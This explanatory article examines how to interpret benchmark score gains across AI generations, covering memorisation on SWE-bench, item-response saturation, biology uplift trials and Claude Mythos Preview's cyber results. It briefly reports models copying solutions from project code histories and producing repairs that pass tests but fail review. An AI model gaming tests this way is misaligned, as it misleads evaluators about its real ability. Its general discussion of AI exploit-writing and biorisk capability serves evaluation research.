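General knowledge of the twelve projects can't easily explain the 17-point drop from Verified to newer issues, because both sets of issues come from the same projects. Liang and colleagues conclude that the models had memorised specific tasks. But experts had removed unclear issues from Verified, and the right file is easier to guess when the issue is clear. The drop for other projects is also hard to interpret, because some, such as PyTorch, are very large and contain more wrong files to choose from.

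In a second, more convincing experiment, Liang and colleagues deleted the functions that the original repair had changed and asked models to write them again. Of the five-token sequences that Claude 4 Opus wrote, 35% matched the real repaired code on Verified, compared with only 18% on newer issues from the same projects. A clearly written issue may help a model find the right solution, but it is much less likely to help it choose the same words as the original repair.

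### Subtracting the gain on new questions

These gaps suggest that familiarity raised the models' scores, but they don't show whether it caused a gain from one model to the next. If two models are equally familiar with a test, both scores are too high and the difference between them may still be accurate. To find out, a tester can give both models the old questions and a matched set of new ones, then calculate

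effect of familiarity = gain on old questions − gain on new questions

Economists call this a difference-in-differences. If the new questions happen to be two points harder for both models, those two points cancel out.

School arithmetic provided an early example. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) introduced GSM1k, a set of new problems meant to match the public test GSM8K. Llama-2-70B scored 53.8% on the old test and 51.6% on the new one. Xwin-Math-13B, a smaller model fine-tuned for mathematics, scored 61.3% and 52.9%. The calculation is

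(61.3 − 53.8) − (52.9 − 51.6) = 7.5 − 1.3 = 6.2

Of Xwin's 7.5-point lead, 6.2 points didn't carry over to new problems. Each test has more than a thousand problems, so the standard error of that 6.2-point figure is at most about 3 points, which makes luck an unlikely but possible explanation.

*GSM-Symbolic* (2024) turned GSM8K questions into templates so that a program could change the names and numbers. The new versions need the same steps as the originals, although different numbers can make the arithmetic harder.

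In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) kept each bug from SWE-bench Verified but disguised the project around it. They reworded the issue, consistently renamed files and functions, reordered the code and rewrote the part near the bug. For example, Django's "QuerySet" might become "LedgerSuite". The disguise lowered GPT-5.4-mini's score from 46.8% to 35.6%, GPT 5.1's from 44.6% to 36.2% and DeepSeek-v4-Flash's from 72.8% to 66.8%. Renaming alone lowered each model's score by 6 to 7 points, while rewording the issue lowered it by at most 2.

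The next table shows the calculation for their results and those of Liang and colleagues. "New" means disguised tasks in the first two rows and newer issues from the same projects in the last two.

| Task and models compared | Gain on old | Gain on new | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairing code: GPT 5.1 to GPT-5.4-mini | +2.2 | −0.6 | +2.8 |
| Repairing code: GPT 5.1 to DeepSeek-v4-Flash | +28.2 | +30.6 | −2.4 |
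| Naming the file: Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 4 Opus | +13 | +12 | +1 |
| Matching the real code: Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 4 Opus | +19.9 | +8.4 | +11.5 |

GPT-5.4-mini's small lead over GPT 5.1 disappears on the disguised tasks, though a difference this small could be due to chance. DeepSeek's 28-point lead remains. Familiarity seems to have raised both models' scores by several points, so it explains little or none of the gap between them.

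Claude 4 Opus reproduced much more of the real code than the older Claude model, and the gap was far larger on the old tasks. But its advantage in naming files was almost as large on newer issues. Claude 4 Opus had probably memorised more of the test, but that doesn't seem to be the main reason it was better at finding the right file.

Developers can also remove tasks whose solutions a model may have memorized. According to *SWE-bench*, a summary of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, the company had a Claude model estimate how likely each repair was to have come from memory. If a task was flagged for any model, Anthropic dropped it from every model's score. At the main cut-off for flagging, this removed 8% to 15% of tasks and narrowed Mythos Preview's lead over Claude Opus 4.6 by at most 3.5 points. The check could still miss cases where a model remembered the idea of a repair but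 wrote it differently.

*Cross-Context Verification* (2026) proposes having a model solve the same problem in several separate sessions, on the theory that a memorised answer will hardly vary. But an easy bug may have only one sensible repair, so identical answers alone are weak evidence of memorisation.

### When the subtraction misleads

The calculation assumes that a real improvement would raise both scores equally, which may not be true if the new questions are harder. Suppose a model's ability rises by 1 unit on the scale of the one-parameter formula from item response theory. On questions whose difficulty equals its old ability, its score rises from 50% to 73%. On questions 2 units harder, it rises from 12% to 27%. The difference-in-differences is about 8 points, even though the model has seen none of the questions. Near the top of a test, the error goes the other way. If a model goes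 from 95% to 97% on old questions and from 60% to 75% on new ones, the difference-in-differences is −13 points, which could hide substantial memorisation.

Disguising a task largely avoids this problem because the bug stays the same, but the disguise may itself make the task harder. Chen and colleagues checked this with 110 tasks that were newer than GPT-5.4-mini. The model solved about 17% of them with or without the disguise, which suggests that the disguise didn't add difficulty. But 17% is only 19 tasks. On Verified, GPT-5.4-mini solved about a quarter fewer tasks when they were disguised. The same proportional drop here would be only four or five tasks, so random variation could have masked it.

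Claude 4 Opus may have trained on some of Liang and colleagues' newer issues. Most of these issues date from after the original SWE-bench, which came out in 2023, but Claude 4 Opus came out in 2025. If it did train on some of them, the +1 in the table understates the effect of familiarity.

Both models also need to be tested under the same conditions. GPT 5.1 scored 44.6% in Chen and colleagues' study and 69.8% in Vals AI's, although both let the model run commands through the same program, mini-swe-agent. The 25-point gap probably comes from different settings and is about three times the effect of the disguise. In February 2026, Epoch AI improved the software and raised the token limits it uses for the test, and scores rose significantly without any change to the models.

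Even a perfect comparison can't show how broad the improved skill is. A model trained on thousands of GitHub issues may get better at all GitHub issues, old and new. That is a real skill, and so is knowing Django well, but these skills may not help much with a company's private code. Epoch AI describes the test as mainly measuring the ability to fix simple bugs in a few well-known projects, which is much narrower than "software engineering".

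A repair can also pass the tests without being good. METR asked four people who maintain three of the projects to review 296 AI-written repairs. They would have rejected about half of those that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for their accepting only 68% of the original human repairs. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, more repairs passed the tests, but the share the maintainers would accept hardly rose, and many of the extra passing repairs fell short on code quality. Acceptance also rose more slowly over time than test scores did, but METR calls this weak evidence because the result depends on which models are included.

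*SWE-ABS*, by Yu, Cao and colleagues, introduces stricter tests and reports that about 20% of the repairs accepted from the 30 leading AI agents were wrong. The top agent fell from 78.8% to 62.2% and from first place to fifth. Some of its lead had therefore come from repairs that the original tests should have rejected.

### Newer coding tests

OpenAI recommended a harder successor, SWE-bench Pro, where it had found fewer and milder signs of contamination. Hyrax's *SWE-Bench Pro Is Broken. So Is Your Procurement Logic* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 after finding that about 30% of the 731 public tasks were broken. Artificial Analysis had already dropped the test from its rankings. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, some models had copied solutions from the projects' code histories instead of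 solving the tasks.

*SWE Atlas* (2026) covers other kinds of programming work, such as writing tests and reorganising code. It also compares successful answers with the reference solutions. In test writing, the two typically shared only about 10% of their added lines, which makes word-for-word copying unlikely, at least for that kind of task.

FrontierCode gives more weight to quality. More than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks for projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task, according to *Introducing FrontierCode* by the coding company Cognition. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* explains that the grading combines hidden tests with a maintainer's list of requirements, including the project's coding conventions. But the projects are public, so testers will still need new tasks for comparison if they want to attribute a future gain to better programming.

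## What newer models can do on biology tests that older ones could not

AI companies use biology tests to judge whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, so misexplaining a score gain could do more harm here than in coding. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*, an analysis for Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) counted the evaluations of this risk that companies reported. Benchmarks made up about 40% of the evaluations from Anthropic, 50% from OpenAI and 80% from Google DeepMind.

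In the RAND report *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (2026), Ellison, Lee and colleagues studied what biology benchmarks reveal about abilities that newer models have and older ones lacked. They combined item response theory with a taxonomy for interpreting the tasks. They found that many tasks no longer provide useful information, although some still separate stronger models from weaker ones. Recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that, in theory, matter for real-world risk.

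### When a question stops being informative

A benchmark is saturated when scores are so close to the achievable maximum that it no longer separates models. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) reports saturation in nearly half of 60 language model benchmarks, and more often in older ones. Expert-curated benchmarks resisted saturation better, but keeping the test data private made no difference. Ho and Berg found that most public multiple-choice tests of biological risk had saturated by June 2025.

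Saturation happens one question at a time, and item response theory measures it with a quantity called item information. A question is informative if the chance of success changes quickly with ability and if luck plays a small part in the answer. In the two-parameter model, the chance of success P changes with ability at the rate aP(1 − P), where a is the question's discrimination. The variance due to luck is P(1 − P). Squaring the rate and dividing by the variance gives

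information = a²P(1 − P)

A question with a discrimination of 1 has an information of 0.25 when a model has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. At a 99% chance, the information is only 0.01, so it takes about 25 such questions to provide as much information as one at 50%.

Information adds up across questions, and the standard error of the ability estimate is one divided by the square root of the total information. If a model has a 50% chance of answering each question correctly, a hundred questions give a standard error of 0.2. If the chance is 99%, the standard error is 1. The easier test could therefore miss a rise of 1 in ability, which would take a model from 50% to 73% on a question of medium difficulty.

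A question that every model passes adds one point to every score, so it doesn't help distinguish between models. The results also can't show how easy the question is, because any sufficiently low difficulty fits them equally well. A question that every model fails doesn't distinguish between them either, but it may start to do so when stronger models arrive, unless its answer key is wrong. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* builds on the idea that a question too hard for a weak model may be informative about a strong one.

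Besides writing harder questions, evaluators can respond to saturation by comparing how models solve the existing ones. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) points out that models with the same accuracy may solve the same questions in different ways, and those differences may still show which model is more capable. But the differences are hard to judge when models change a lot. Judges from late 2024 that compared pairs of answers couldn't reliably estimate the capabilities of the first reasoning models of early 2025.

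### Two generations on the same questions

Here is an invented biology test of 200 questions, with the number that an older and a newer model answer correctly.

| Questions | Number | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every model passes | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Every model fails | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Informative, recalled knowledge | 20 | 14 | 15 |
| Informative, troubleshooting | 20 | 8 | 15 |
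| Informative, planning | 20 | 5 | 6 |
| Total | 200 | 127 | 136 |

The newer model answers nine more questions correctly, and seven of the nine are troubleshooting questions. This raises the total score from 63.5% to 68%, and the score on the 60 informative questions from 45% to 60%. The second increase is larger only because the same nine questions are divided by 60 instead of 200. Removing the other 140 questions makes it easier to see that most of the gain is in troubleshooting.

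The table is much less useful for planning, which only 20 of the test's 200 questions cover. With so few questions, the standard error of the difference between the two models is about 14 percentage points, so the observed gain of 5 points is compatible with a real gain of 25 points or with a decline. A developer couldn't use this test to rule out an improvement in planning.

Testers can also exaggerate a newer model's progress if they choose the informative questions by keeping only those the older model failed. Suppose two equally able models each answer half of a test correctly, partly by luck. On the questions that remain, the older model necessarily scores 0%, while the newer one scores about 50% if the luck is independent, which looks like a huge advance. Testers can avoid this error by using other models' results to choose the questions.

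### Why gains show up on difficult tasks

Ellison and colleagues found that gains were concentrated in difficult tasks, as one would expect from almost any improvement. Under the one-parameter formula, a rise in general ability from 1 to 3 adds 4 percentage points to the expected score on an easy question (difficulty −2) and 46 on a hard one (difficulty 2).

To attribute the gains to a risky skill, a researcher would have to compare score gains on risk-relevant tasks with those on equally difficult biology tasks that have little to do with risk. If scores rose more on the risk-relevant tasks, that would suggest a specific skill, or leaked questions, rather than general progress.

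The scores don't measure real-world risk, so people have to judge from theory whether success on a task would help anyone cause harm. A model that now passes difficult, risk-relevant tasks is still a greater concern than one that doesn't, even if it improved because of general progress.

### Recalled knowledge, troubleshooting or planning

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) is useful for identifying a specific gain because it concentrates on one kind of work, troubleshooting virology experiments. SecureBio, a biosecurity research organisation, developed its 322 questions. Some include images, and many depend on practical knowledge that the test's makers tried to ensure could not be found by searching online. Ho and Berg consider the VCT much more informative about risk than two other common benchmarks, LAB-Bench and WMDP. They cite an average score of 22.1% for expert virologists who answered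 questions in their own specialities with internet access.

Models quickly overtook those experts. OpenAI's GPT-4o matched the median virologist, according to the summary of a talk by SecureBio's Bryce Cai (2025), *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*. A reasoning model later outperformed 94% of them. In April 2026, SecureBio tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which scored 52.0% and beat every expert who had taken the test. Comparing models with these experts can no longer show progress, though scores on the test can still rise.

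The scoring makes the gap look larger because a test-taker has to pick out every correct statement from a list to get a question right, with no partial credit. If each question had five statements and errors were independent, a score of 22% would mean judging 74% of the statements correctly, and a score of 52% would mean judging 88% correctly. A modest improvement on single statements can therefore produce a large rise in the total score.

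SecureBio gave GPT-5.5 three other written tests. The last column lists models that scored higher than GPT-5.5 on the questions they answered, with the share of questions each refused to answer.

| Test | Subject | GPT-5.5 | Higher-scoring models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Virology troubleshooting | 52.0% | None |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Practical molecular biology | 56.2% | Claude Opus 4 (over half refused) |
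| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Practical virology of special concern for misuse | 64.7% | Claude Opus 4 (over 90%), GPT-5.4 (35%) |
| World Class Bio | Very rare expert knowledge | 53.2% | GPT-5.2, GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.4 (about 16% each) |

GPT-5.5 seems to have got better at troubleshooting, but it is unclear whether it also got better at recalling rare knowledge, because GPT-5.4 refused about 16% of the World Class Bio questions. GPT-5.4 scored 57.2% on the questions it answered. Its score on the whole test would have been 48% if it had failed all the others and 64% if it had passed them all. GPT-5.5's score is inside that range, so its knowledge may have risen, fallen or stayed the same.

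The tests also don't separate the two abilities cleanly. World Class Bio includes questions on experimental design, and troubleshooting an experiment requires knowing some biology. A higher VCT score could also come from reading images better. SecureBio scores the text-only questions separately, so a gain only on the full test would suggest this cause.

Planning is the hardest of the three to assess. SecureBio's benchmark for protein design begins with a planning task, but GPT-5.5 included a refusal in every answer, though it often went on to provide much of what the task had asked for. The score that excludes refusals therefore had no answers to count. On a separate set of agent tasks, GPT-5.5 did at least as well as GPT-5.4 but did not set a new record.

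SecureBio's best evidence on planning is qualitative. Three experts spent about 22 hours talking to two pre-release versions and judged the models' research plans to be similar to ambitious postdoctoral projects. In one case, GPT-5.5 proposed experiments that largely matched a completed but unpublished study, so it can't simply have remembered the paper. The experts had difficulty comparing GPT-5.5 with GPT-5.4 because the two had different safeguards. Their judgement therefore shows that GPT-5.5 could plan well, but gives little evidence about whether it planned better than GPT-5.4.

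A model can also know a fact but fail to use it when it is needed. In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (2026), Lee, Worland and colleagues at RAND tested seven AI agents on software for biological research. According to the blog post *Five things (July 2, 2026)*, many of the agents were right about 80% of the time when asked to name the tool for a stated function. All of them did worse when they had to make the same choice during a realistic task. Scores on the simpler kind of test could therefore reach their ceiling while agents still had much to improve in the more useful skill of choosing tools as they work.

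Newer tests are designed to measure research judgement more directly. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes one in which OpenAI's model estimates how likely an experiment is to support a hypothesis. The answers come from 21 experimental results that seven academics haven't shared publicly, so the model is unlikely to have seen them in training. But with so few results, each one changes the share of correct predictions by almost five percentage points, so only a large gain between two models would stand out.

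### Novices working with models

Anthropic's threshold for chemical and biological weapons depends on how much a model could help people with basic technical training. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested this for work done entirely on a computer. Ten people without a science background answered written questions, alternating between access to AI models and access to only the internet. Another 47 people with technical backgrounds and programming skills were each assigned to one of these conditions for longer tasks. The study used eight benchmarks and gave participants up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

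Zhang and colleagues report that novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate, but the interval they give for this figure (2.63 to 6.87) is for an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a correct answer. Accuracy itself rose about 3.5-fold, from about 5% to just over 17%, which is still a large effect. On VCT, novices scored 5% with the internet alone and 28% with models, while experts without models scored 22%.

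The models often scored higher alone than novices did when using them. On the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, models alone scored 49%, novices using them scored 25%, and experts scored 33%. Novices can therefore miss out on much of a model's ability, so a ten-point gain in the model's score may raise a novice's score by much less. It could also raise it by more, if the newer model gave clearer explanations or needed less careful prompting.

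On one long virology task, access to models made no clear difference. Participants scored 53% with models and 58% without. Both groups had received the key scientific paper, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this removed the models' main advantage of finding relevant literature. If so, some of the models' help on other tasks may have come from better searching rather than better reasoning. But this result is weak evidence because some models refused to answer and participants didn't receive a required part of the instructions.

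The participants knew whether they had access to models, and a few found some of the questions from two public benchmarks online. The effect is probably too large for either problem to explain fully. A more important limitation for explaining score gains is that the trial compared people who had models with people who didn't, so it shows that the 2025 models helped but not which of their abilities were new.

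### From the computer to the laboratory

Ho and Berg argue that written tests miss two of the main obstacles to making a biological weapon: access to a suitable laboratory and the hands-on skill learned through laboratory work, which they call somatic tacit knowledge. A low score is therefore reassuring, since a model that lacks the knowledge probably can't help much, but a high score leaves it unclear how much the model could help.

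Ho and Berg also give reasons not to rely too heavily on this objection. Expert virologists don't seem to regard hands-on skill as much more important than the other obstacles, some practical knowledge can be put into words, and many people already have access to laboratories. Ho and Berg thought Anthropic was largely justified in applying stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in 2025, because the company had said only that it could not rule out the danger.

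Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested the objection in a real laboratory. They randomly assigned 153 novices to work for eight weeks with the internet alone or with the internet and leading AI models, including several that Zhang and colleagues had used. The five tasks modelled skills involved in producing a virus. In the group with models, 5.2% completed the three core tasks, compared with 6.6% in the other group. Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 27% and 12%.

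So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. It had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success on the core tasks. A later analysis pooling the tasks estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with models also got further at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. On the task with the most successes, growing cells, 69% succeeded with models and 55% without, an odds ratio of about 1.8, compared with 4.16 in the computer-based trial.

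Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, which fits the idea that some laboratory skills are easier to show than to describe. A lack of physical skill could explain the small effect, but so could bad advice from the models.

In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues (2026) looked for such advice in the participants' conversations with the models and in their laboratory notebooks. They focused on one task, in which participants had to choose materials and a method before starting the physical work. The original study counted a participant's choice as correct if the right materials were among those requested, but the notebooks showed that many participants then used the wrong ones.

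| People with access to models | Original count | Reanalysis |
|---|---|---|
| Requested materials | 60 | 60 |
| Made the right choices | 56 | 29 |
| Completed the task | 12 | 12 |
| Success rate after the right choices | 21% | 41% |

Both columns end with 12 successes out of 60, but they lead to different estimates of how much a newer model could help. If a better model had led all 60 people to the right choices and their hands-on skill had stayed the same, about 13 would have completed the task by the original count and about 25 by the reanalysis. The second figure may be too high, since people who chose correctly may also have been more careful in the laboratory.

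Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that held participants back, and that they handle poorly written prompts much better. This is unusually direct evidence of a new ability, because the mistakes came from real novices' work and not from an exam. However, the evidence concerns only the models' advice, and people can misunderstand good advice or carry it out badly.

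According to Cai's talk, SecureBio validated AI-written protocols in laboratories, though a protocol that works may still be too difficult for a novice. Computer tests can also come closer to laboratory work. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (2026) introduces a benchmark of 100 routine tasks in which agents interpret raw experimental data. OpenAI argues that tests built on figures from scientific papers may miss the ambiguity of everyday results.

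Neither trial randomly assigned people to either an older or a newer model, which would be the most direct way to measure what a new generation adds. Such a trial would need about 430 people in each group, more than five times as many as Hong and colleagues had, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in completion from 5% to 10%. Measuring how far people get through the intermediate steps would probably require fewer, because most people make some progress even if they never finish.

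## Whether Claude Mythos Preview improved at finding or exploiting software flaws

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it decided not to release to the public because of its ability to attack software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a programme that gave selected companies and open-source projects access so they could repair their software before attackers had a similar model. Anthropic said that AI models had become good at both spotting flaws and working out how to exploit them, and that Mythos Preview "demonstrates a leap in these cyber skills". Two months later, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) examined the public evidence for each skill separately.

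Finding a flaw means locating a weakness in software. Exploiting a flaw means using a known weakness to make the software do something its owner hasn't authorised. Epoch concluded that Mythos Preview was clearly much better than earlier models at exploiting flaws, but Epoch was less sure how much better the model was at finding them.

### Exploiting known flaws

Epoch combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into a Cyber-ECI, a version of its single capability scale. On this index, Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

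The index alone can't show which skill improved. Epoch says the benchmarks mostly measure exploiting, but several also require a model to find the flaw. Much of Mythos Preview's lead came from four sources. Two of them, a set of simulated network attacks and a test on cryptocurrency contracts, require both skills. In the other two, ExploitBench and ExploitGym, the model is told what the flaw is, so a gain there is much less likely to come from better finding.

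*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) gives Anthropic's account of the results on both. ExploitBench contains 41 flaws, since repaired, from the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. It measures how far a model gets, from triggering a flaw to using it to run arbitrary code. All the models could trigger the flaws. With the standard software, only Mythos Preview managed to run arbitrary code, on 21 of the 41.

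ExploitGym has 898 flaws and gives models two hours for each. Mythos Preview exploited the intended flaw in 157 cases and Claude Opus 4.6 in 15. Including successes through other flaws raises the totals to 226 and 36, which reduces Mythos Preview's lead from about tenfold to sixfold. The stricter count is the better measure of exploiting, because a model that uses another flaw also had to find it.

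An experiment with the Firefox browser most cleanly separates finding flaws from exploiting them. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) reports that Opus 4.6 turned flaws it had found in Firefox into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, the new model produced 181 working exploits. Both models started from flaws that Opus 4.6 had found, so better finding can't explain the difference. Anthropic ran these tests on its own models, but the gap is too large to attribute to small differences in set-up.

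### How the gap to GPT-5.5 stayed hidden

In May 2026, the essay *How good is Mythos?* pooled the cybersecurity results then available and estimated that Mythos Preview was only 0.75 months ahead of trend, while GPT-5.5 was 1.36 months ahead.

One reason for the low estimate is that some testers had used an earlier version of Mythos Preview. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs a test called The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network that has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the earlier version completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps per attempt, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. GPT-5.5 did about as well as the earlier version.

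AISI then received a newer version with the same name. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, while GPT-5.5 completed it in 3 of 10. The newer version also completed a second exercise, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had completed that exercise before. With only ten attempts each, luck could easily explain the difference between the two models on The Last Ones, so ExploitBench and ExploitGym are stronger evidence of a gap.

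The other reason was saturation. On CyberGym, where models must crash a program given a description of a known flaw, Mythos Preview scored 83.1% and GPT-5.5 scored 81.8%. The essay calls this its strongest evidence against a large jump. But Epoch suspects the test is essentially saturated even at these scores, because some descriptions are too vague and the instructions don't make it clear that a crash caused by a different flaw earns nothing. CyberGym also stops at the crash, a stage every model on ExploitBench could reach, so it could miss a large difference in what models can do afterwards.

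### More recorded flaws and more money

Epoch found no unsaturated benchmark for finding flaws in source code, so it looked at how many flaws organisations had recorded. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. This looks like strong evidence of a better model, but the count depends on two things:

flaws found = amount of searching × flaws found per unit of searching

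An increase of 262% means 3.6 times as many flaws. This could have happened if organisations searched 3.6 times as much with a model no better than the last one, or twice as much with a model 1.8 times as productive. Searching certainly increased, because Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in free usage, and OpenAI had a similar programme.

Later counts are also weak evidence that Mythos Preview improved, because more organisations were taking part. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced the addition of about 150 organisations to the original 50 or so. Anthropic's public record of its findings also includes flaws found by other Claude models, so a rise in that total is even weaker evidence about Mythos Preview.

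Comparisons within one organisation remove some of the differences. In a May update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic reports that Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. The software was nearly the same, but the update doesn't give the amount of searching in each case.

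Another of Anthropic's tests comes closer to a fair comparison. Carlini and colleagues gave each model one run at each of about 7,000 starting points in open-source programs. Opus 4.6 caused roughly 250 to 275 crashes at the two lowest levels of severity, and Mythos Preview caused 595. Epoch cites figures from June in which Mythos Preview caused a crash 76.7% of the time, Opus 4.8 61.5%, and the newer Mythos 5 80%.

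These models had to find the flaws themselves, so the results suggest a real gain in finding flaws. However, a model must also trigger a flaw to cause a crash, and a run may use more computation with one model than with another.

### Whether older models could find the same flaws

The strongest case against a large gain in finding flaws comes from curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Its developers had already searched the code with several AI tools. Mythos Preview reported five security flaws, and the developers confirmed one, of low severity. Curl's lead developer saw no evidence that Mythos Preview found more advanced problems than earlier tools had.

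Epoch infers that earlier AI tools had already found nearly everything Mythos Preview could have found in curl. That is plausible, but Mythos Preview searched last, after the easier flaws were gone. Even a model twice as good at finding flaws would find few if few were left. A fairer comparison would run old and new models on the same copy of the code, from before any of these searches.

Other researchers used different models to look for the flaws that Anthropic had showcased. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort reports that small, cheap models recovered much of the same analysis. His company, AISLE, makes AI security tools and argues that the system around the model matters more than the model itself. The forum post *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* notes that all eight models in one AISLE test detected a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system, but AISLE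 had isolated the relevant code for them. According to *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overstated?*, the models also received a description of the flaw to look for and other hints.

Recognising a flaw in a short piece of code is only part of finding it. A commenter on the forum post points out that AISLE's models also raised 12 false alarms in 18 tests on harmless code. Suppose five of a program's 1,000 pieces of code contain a flaw. A model that caught all five but had that false-alarm rate would also flag about 663 harmless pieces, so fewer than one in a hundred of its reports would be real.

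Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* describes a harder test, in which five older or open models received a whole file. Each had eight attempts to find one of the showcased flaws, in the OpenBSD operating system, and none gave a completely correct answer. The open model Qwen 3.6-plus came closest, identifying the right function every time but making it the main finding only once.

Eight attempts are too few to show that a model can't find a flaw. A model that succeeds in 1% of attempts has a 92% chance of failing all eight, but a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 300. Anthropic ran Mythos Preview on OpenBSD about a thousand times, which cost nearly $20,000, and reported this flaw as the most serious one found there.

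Anthropic also told each copy of Mythos Preview to focus on a different file. Cheaper models could work through a program in the same way, which makes AISLE's use of isolated code somewhat less artificial. Vidoc Security's *We reproduced Anthropic's Mythos findings with public models* describes a similar attempt with GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6, which examined programs in chunks. Vidoc concludes that public models already have the capabilities Anthropic highlighted.

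When AISI had several leading models look for weaknesses in its own test environment, they all found some worth fixing. This supports the view that finding flaws was already a common skill, but it doesn't show that the models were equally good at it. Schneier says in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that it is simply not true that Mythos Preview is better at finding flaws than other models. The crash results count against such a firm denial, although his complaint that Anthropic withheld too much data is reasonable.

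### False positives and severity

Epoch thinks Mythos Preview's advantage in finding flaws is mainly that it reports fewer false positives and better judges which flaws are serious. A security team that can check 100 reports a week would confirm 90 flaws instead of 50 if the share of reports describing real flaws rose from 50% to 90%, even if the model detected no more flaws than before.

Checking reports has been a bottleneck. Five months into Project Glasswing, only 9.8% of the findings had reached the people who maintain the software, according to VulnCheck, a company that tracks software flaws.

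Security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic, checked 1,752 reports that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical in severity. They judged 90.6% to be real flaws and 62.4% to be real flaws of high or critical severity. In an earlier sample of 198 reports, experts gave exactly the same severity rating as the model 89% of the time. The later sample contained only reports with high ratings, so it would contain more overestimates.

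These figures show that Mythos Preview's reports were usually right, but not that they were right more often than an older model's. Opus 4.6 had sent Firefox's developers 112 reports, and all of them described real flaws. Those flaws were errors in how a program uses memory, which software can check automatically, so the accuracy of reports depends as much on the kind of flaw as on the model.

Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, considered Mythos Preview's false positive rate lower than that of human testers. But Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reports a rate of about 30% at the security company Palo Alto Networks, which used Mythos Preview with two other models. The rate fell after the company adapted the model to its own systems. The security company XBOW found that Mythos Preview sometimes overstated how much a flaw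 mattered.

Even if false positives did fall, that may not be a separate improvement in finding flaws. Epoch suggests that the fall is partly due to Mythos Preview being good at writing exploits, since a working exploit proves that a flaw is real. Better exploit writing would then lead to more confirmed flaws even if the model was no better at noticing suspicious code.

### Equal budgets

Benchmark scores also depend on the limit testers usually set on the total number of tokens a model can read and write during a task. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model completed The Last Ones with a limit below 30 million tokens. At a limit of 10 million, Mythos Preview and every older model would therefore have tied at zero completions.

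A larger token limit can also be mistaken for a better model. AISI measures the length of a cybersecurity task by the time a human expert would need, and estimates the length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For the best models, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased this length from about 2 hours to 14. AISI had estimated in February that the length was doubling every 4.7 months, and at that rate the same increase would take about 13 months. Testers who gave an old model 2.5 million tokens and an equally able new one 50 million could therefore have reported more than a year of progress.

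Using the same small limit for both models avoids that mistake but can hide real progress. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They found that newer models usually did better at large budgets, where they solved harder tasks and solved them more reliably. The researchers recommend comparing model generations at the same budget, over a wide range of budgets, and reporting other test conditions, such as whether a model can submit several answers and whether it is told which are correct.

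Larger computation budgets may raise scores for exploiting flaws more than scores for finding them. AISI found that extra computation helps most when a model can check its own work. A model can usually test whether an exploit works, but when it finds no flaw, it can't easily tell whether it missed one or there were none.

Equal token limits don't mean equal costs either. *How good is Mythos?* estimates that GPT-5.5 was four to five times cheaper per token than Mythos Preview, so it might have performed better at the same cost. The security company Irregular suggests measuring cost per success, according to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*. A model that succeeds in 30% of attempts at $10 each costs about $33 per success, while one that succeeds in 10% of attempts at $2 each costs $20. The second model may be more useful to an attacker who can tolerate failed attempts,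 even though it is less capable.

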